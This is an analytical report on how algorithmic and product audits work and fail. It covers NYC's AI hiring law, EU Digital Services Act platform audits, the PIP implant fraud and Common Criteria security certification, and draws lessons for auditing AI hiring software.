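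The vendor tried to remove bias from each model before release. In an earlier study that pymetrics had funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and confirmed that the training included a constraint against adverse impact. That constraint evidently did not guarantee fair results in use. Only about 40 per cent of applicants in the later study had stated their race, but its sample is large enough to show that a ratio pooled across jobs cannot rule out adverse impact in each one. The supermarket's auditor would need separate figures for warehouse workers and managers.

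### Weak enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. New York State's Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined its work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. They also made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, and 75 per cent never reached the department.

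The department had a written procedure for these reviews and access to the city's technology office, but had used neither. A careful check of 32 companies' documents was enough to find 17 possible problems, without any access to the software. Any AI standard that depends on public authorities to catch bad audits risks the same failure.

The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that it has since received a new commissioner, more money and a research division, and has taken an interest in algorithmic decisions. Enforcement may improve, but the law would still set no minimum ratio.

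Even without enforcement, the law led some employers to avoid automated tools altogether, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). It is unclear whether this helped applicants, because human recruiters can also be biased and no law requires employers to audit them.

### The criterion audit

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) proposes a more demanding method, the "criterion audit". An independent auditor decides whether a system meets a published list of conditions, each precise enough to check against evidence. The paper draws on its writers' experience of auditing hiring tools under Local Law 144 and models the procedure on financial auditing.

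The auditor first finds out what the tool does and how people use it. The company then submits evidence for each criterion, and the auditor verifies it, for example by watching staff repeat a calculation. Finally, the auditor publishes a conclusion on every criterion and an overall result. Local Law 144 requires only the statistics, but the proposal has three groups of criteria.

| Group | Examples of what the company must show | In the hiring program |
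|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact (8 criteria) | What it tested, on which data, what counts as selection, and all impact ratios | Why it counts interviews and not job offers |
| Governance (3 criteria) | Somebody is responsible for bias and has done the work | The responsible manager can demand changes to the product |
| Risk assessment (3 criteria) | It has identified and evaluated the risks of bias | Recruiters may look only at the first page of results |

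Findings from each group are meant to inform the others. If the risk assessment shows that recruiters rarely look beyond the first page, the auditor should check whether the impact ratio measures who appears on that page, which would reveal the weakness of the median score.

This clearly improves on a table of ratios alone. However, the main criteria require a company to disclose its impact ratios but set no minimum. A program with a ratio of 0.60 could therefore meet the disclosure criterion, and a reader might mistake the resulting certificate for proof of fairness.

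The proposal also needs protection against companies shopping for lenient auditors. The paper warns that auditors who adopt stricter independence rules than Local Law 144 requires may lose business. Its remedy, publishing the criteria and results, would at least let buyers see which auditors require less of companies.

### Large platforms and their auditors

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to commission an independent audit every year. The audit covers duties such as removing illegal content, protecting children and managing "systemic risks", which include harm to public debate. The first reports appeared at the end of 2024 and covered 19 services and 178 obligations, according to Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes*.

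Accounting firms carried out most of the first audits under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). According to *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025), EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, KPMG audited TikTok, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn. X chose FTI Consulting, a smaller firm.

According to KPMG, 18 of the 19 services received a negative opinion, meaning an adverse or qualified one. But Holznagel, who read most of the reports, found few serious failures in them. Both can be true because an auditor can qualify an opinion over a few of the 178 obligations, so the number of negative opinions is a poor measure of how thoroughly the auditors looked.

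Holznagel's main complaint is that auditors avoided interpreting the law. When EY audited Facebook, it used the legal text as its criterion and added the company's own definition where the text was vague. For example, the law requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post plainly illegal content. Facebook's threshold started at seven violations in a year, and the penalty was a 24-hour block within a country or region. An auditor who accepts the company's definition can establish only that the company follows its own rule. Under its contract with Meta, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation.

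Auditors also skipped some of the most disputed duties. EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG gave none on six for TikTok. Both said the European Commission was investigating and might have contrary evidence. Holznagel finds no legal basis for this. X was also under investigation, but FTI still assessed the duties involved and reported that it had seen no evidence of robust risk assessments. FTI also used a published test to measure how readable X's terms were, so readers could see what it meant by "clear".

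*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared how the audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok covered advertising aimed at minors, advertising based on sensitive data, and explanations of how the platforms recommend content. It found that the auditors' methods were inconsistent and their technical work was often shallow. Tech Policy Press likewise found that auditors assessing the same duties had different expectations and used different terms.

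One reason is that the auditors used ISAE 3000, a general standard for assurance work that covers how to gather evidence but not what a good recommendation system does. Auditors using it inspect documents, interview staff, and watch or repeat a process. These methods work well for an approval procedure in an accounts department, which will probably run the same way tomorrow, but less well for a recommendation system, which responds to each user and changes constantly.

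The documents can also be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite research on TikTok's explanations of why a user sees a video. For accounts that had never commented on anything, 34 per cent of the videos came with the explanation that the user had commented on similar ones. An auditor who checked only that every video had an explanation would have passed this feature.

Solarova and colleagues want auditors to create simulated users and record what the platform shows them. They illustrate the method with the ban on profiling-based advertising to minors. It would also suit the hiring program, since an auditor could submit invented applicants to the live service without telling the provider which ones they were. It works less well for rare faults, which may take thousands of simulated users to find.

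A company could still change auditors after publishing a critical audit. X replaced FTI with BDO before the second round of reports in November 2025, instead of working towards FTI's recommendations, according to the DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). This does not prove that X wanted a more lenient auditor. A rule could require companies to explain such a change and the new auditor to follow up every open recommendation.

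The second round of audits grew to 21 platforms and two search engines, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). This scheme still improves on the AI Act's rules for hiring software by requiring an outside audit every year and letting approved researchers request data. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) argues that the AI Act should offer similar access. It classes auditors hired by a company as "second-party" because the contract gives them a reason to please the company. Researchers and journalists have no such contract, but without access to data they can usually test a system only from the outside.

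### Breast implants filled with industrial silicone

The best-known failure of a European notified body involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company whose breast implants went to several hundred thousand women worldwide. PIP had approval to use medical-grade silicone gel, but from the early 2000s it filled many of the implants with a much cheaper industrial silicone.

TÜV Rheinland, the German notified body responsible, approved PIP's design file and quality system and regularly visited the factory. It announced the visits in advance, so employees could hide the industrial silicone. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. A French court convicted PIP's founder of aggravated fraud in 2013.

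A German patient sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have shown that the company was not buying enough of the approved gel. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the old law required notified bodies to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records only if they had evidence that a device might not comply. Without such checks, however, a notified body might never get that evidence.

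The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 closed much of the gap. Notified bodies must now visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test samples of their devices. National and EU experts jointly examine each notified body before a state can designate it.

The EU's stricter medical device regulation did not have enough assessors when it began to apply in May 2021. Only about 20 assessors, known as notified bodies, had qualified under it, compared with about 50 under the old rules. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted roughly 8,100 applications and received about 2,000 certificates. In 2023 the EU gave many older devices until the end of 2027 or 2028 to comply, partly to prevent shortages in hospitals, so patients had to rely for longer on devices certified under the old rules.

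A similar fraud is possible with AI. A provider could have its hiring program assessed with an expensive language model and then run a cheaper one for customers. The file and test results would be accurate, but they would describe a different product. An auditor could look for this by sending test résumés to the live service without warning, or by comparing the provider's bills from its model supplier with the number of applicants it ranked. This is easier than cutting open implants, because software can compare a digital fingerprint of the running version with that of the assessed one. But somebody has to require the check. The AI Act allows providers of hiring programs to assess themselves, and those assessments will not include unannounced inspections.

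Honest manufacturers can also make bad products, and surprise visits do little to prevent this. The sepsis model failed in Michigan because of how its maker had defined sepsis, and anyone could read that definition.

### Thirty years of security certificates

The Common Criteria, published as ISO/IEC 15408, address the lack of a single meaning for "secure", a problem AI standards also face with "fair". A protection profile lists the security requirements for a type of product, such as firewalls or smart cards. The maker of a particular product writes a "security target", which describes what the product protects, against which threats and under which assumptions. A licensed laboratory checks the product against this document, and a national authority reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

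Seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs) indicate how closely the laboratory examines a product. At EAL1, it mainly checks that the product's functions work as described. At EAL4, it also examines the design and a sample of the source code, and at EAL7, the maker must supply a mathematically verified design.

A higher level means a deeper examination, not necessarily stronger protection. Microsoft's Windows 2000 received an EAL4 certificate in 2002 under a profile that assumed users were well managed and not hostile. That assumption did not fit a computer connected to the internet, and Microsoft went on issuing security patches. Buyers could likewise mistake a higher AI Assurance Level for stronger protection. A certificate for the hiring program would have to state its assumptions, such as that recruiters read every application, as prominently as its level.

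About 30 countries recognise one another's certificates, so a maker doesn't have to repeat the process for each government. Since 2014, they have generally limited recognition to products that meet a jointly written profile or to levels up to EAL2, down from EAL4. Countries evidently found it easier to trust a foreign laboratory when both sides had agreed on the tests.

Countries could probably recognise one another's measurements of AI systems before they recognised one another's pass-or-fail decisions. A gap in selection rates that is acceptable in one country may be illegal in another, and the applicants also differ, whereas a weak encryption key is weak everywhere. A laboratory in Singapore could measure how often a program misreads a résumé, and a German authority could apply its own pass mark to the result.

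Certification is slow and expensive. In the 1990s, some makers reported spending more than $1 million on checks comparable to EAL4. Costs later fell, but mid-level projects could still take a year or more and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A certificate covers only one exact version, so a customer may have to choose between the certified version and a newer one with a security patch. The United States responded by replacing general assurance levels with profiles that prescribe specific tests and setting a time limit of about six months, though a language model may have a successor within that time.

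It is also hard to show how much certification improves security. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2006 that the American scheme lacked performance measures, so nobody could easily show that it improved products. Even thorough checks have missed serious faults. In 2017, researchers found that Infineon chips certified at high levels generated encryption keys that an attacker could work out. Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on about 760,000 identity cards. In 2024, the French security laboratory NinjaLab described a different flaw in Infineon's chips that had gone undetected for 14 years and through about 80 high-level evaluations.

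These two cases do not give a failure rate, and researchers examine chips that protect passports and bank cards especially closely. A broader study, *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2024), used software to match certified products with a public database of vulnerabilities. It found that certain security requirements were associated with fewer and less severe vulnerabilities. Products that meet those requirements may differ in other ways, so the association does not prove that the requirements made them safer. Nobody could do a similar study of AI audits today, because there is no common register of audited systems to compare with incident databases.

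The Infineon cases also show the risk of building many products on one certified part. Makers of identity cards and security keys relied on the chip's certificate, so one flaw affected all their products. Hiring programs built on the same language model could likewise share a fault. If an auditor finds such a fault, a register of which model each product uses would show which other providers to warn.

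### What auditors say they lack

AI auditors have described some of the same problems. For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini surveyed 152 people in the field and interviewed ten. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* reports, based on that study, that most audits remain unpublished, often because of clients' confidentiality agreements, and that auditors must devise their own procedures. The three researchers compiled their own list of people to contact, and those who responded may care more about reform than those who did not.

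Access is a recurring complaint. Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners about Local Law 144 in 2024. As Gerchick and colleagues recount, audit firms said they had trouble getting the data they needed and feared that dishonest competitors would exploit the law's vagueness by choosing favourable data. Sixteen interviews are too few to establish how common the access problem is. The employer has the legal duty, but the vendor usually has the model, so an auditor may need cooperation from both.

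Sewandono (2023) interviewed AI auditors at one Dutch accountancy firm for a master's thesis, *Auditing Artificial Intelligence*. Demand for audits was growing, and clients mainly wanted to reassure the public and others with an interest in their systems. The auditors had no set rules to follow, so they compiled a new list of questions for each client from several published frameworks. They had trouble combining the questions and deciding which were relevant. Sewandono merged 14 such frameworks into one, then had people affected by a system rank the topics. In a mock audit of Amsterdam's crowd-monitoring cameras, this narrowed the questions to privacy, transparency and fairness. The method saves time, but it could miss a technical fault that none of the people consulted knew to ask about.

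Better software would solve only part of this. For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale and colleagues interviewed 35 audit practitioners and catalogued several hundred tools. They found many tools for setting standards and running tests, but far less help with discovering harms or getting a company to act on the results. An auditor of the hiring program can use downloaded software to calculate an impact ratio in seconds, but can spend months asking the vendor and the employer for the applicants' records.
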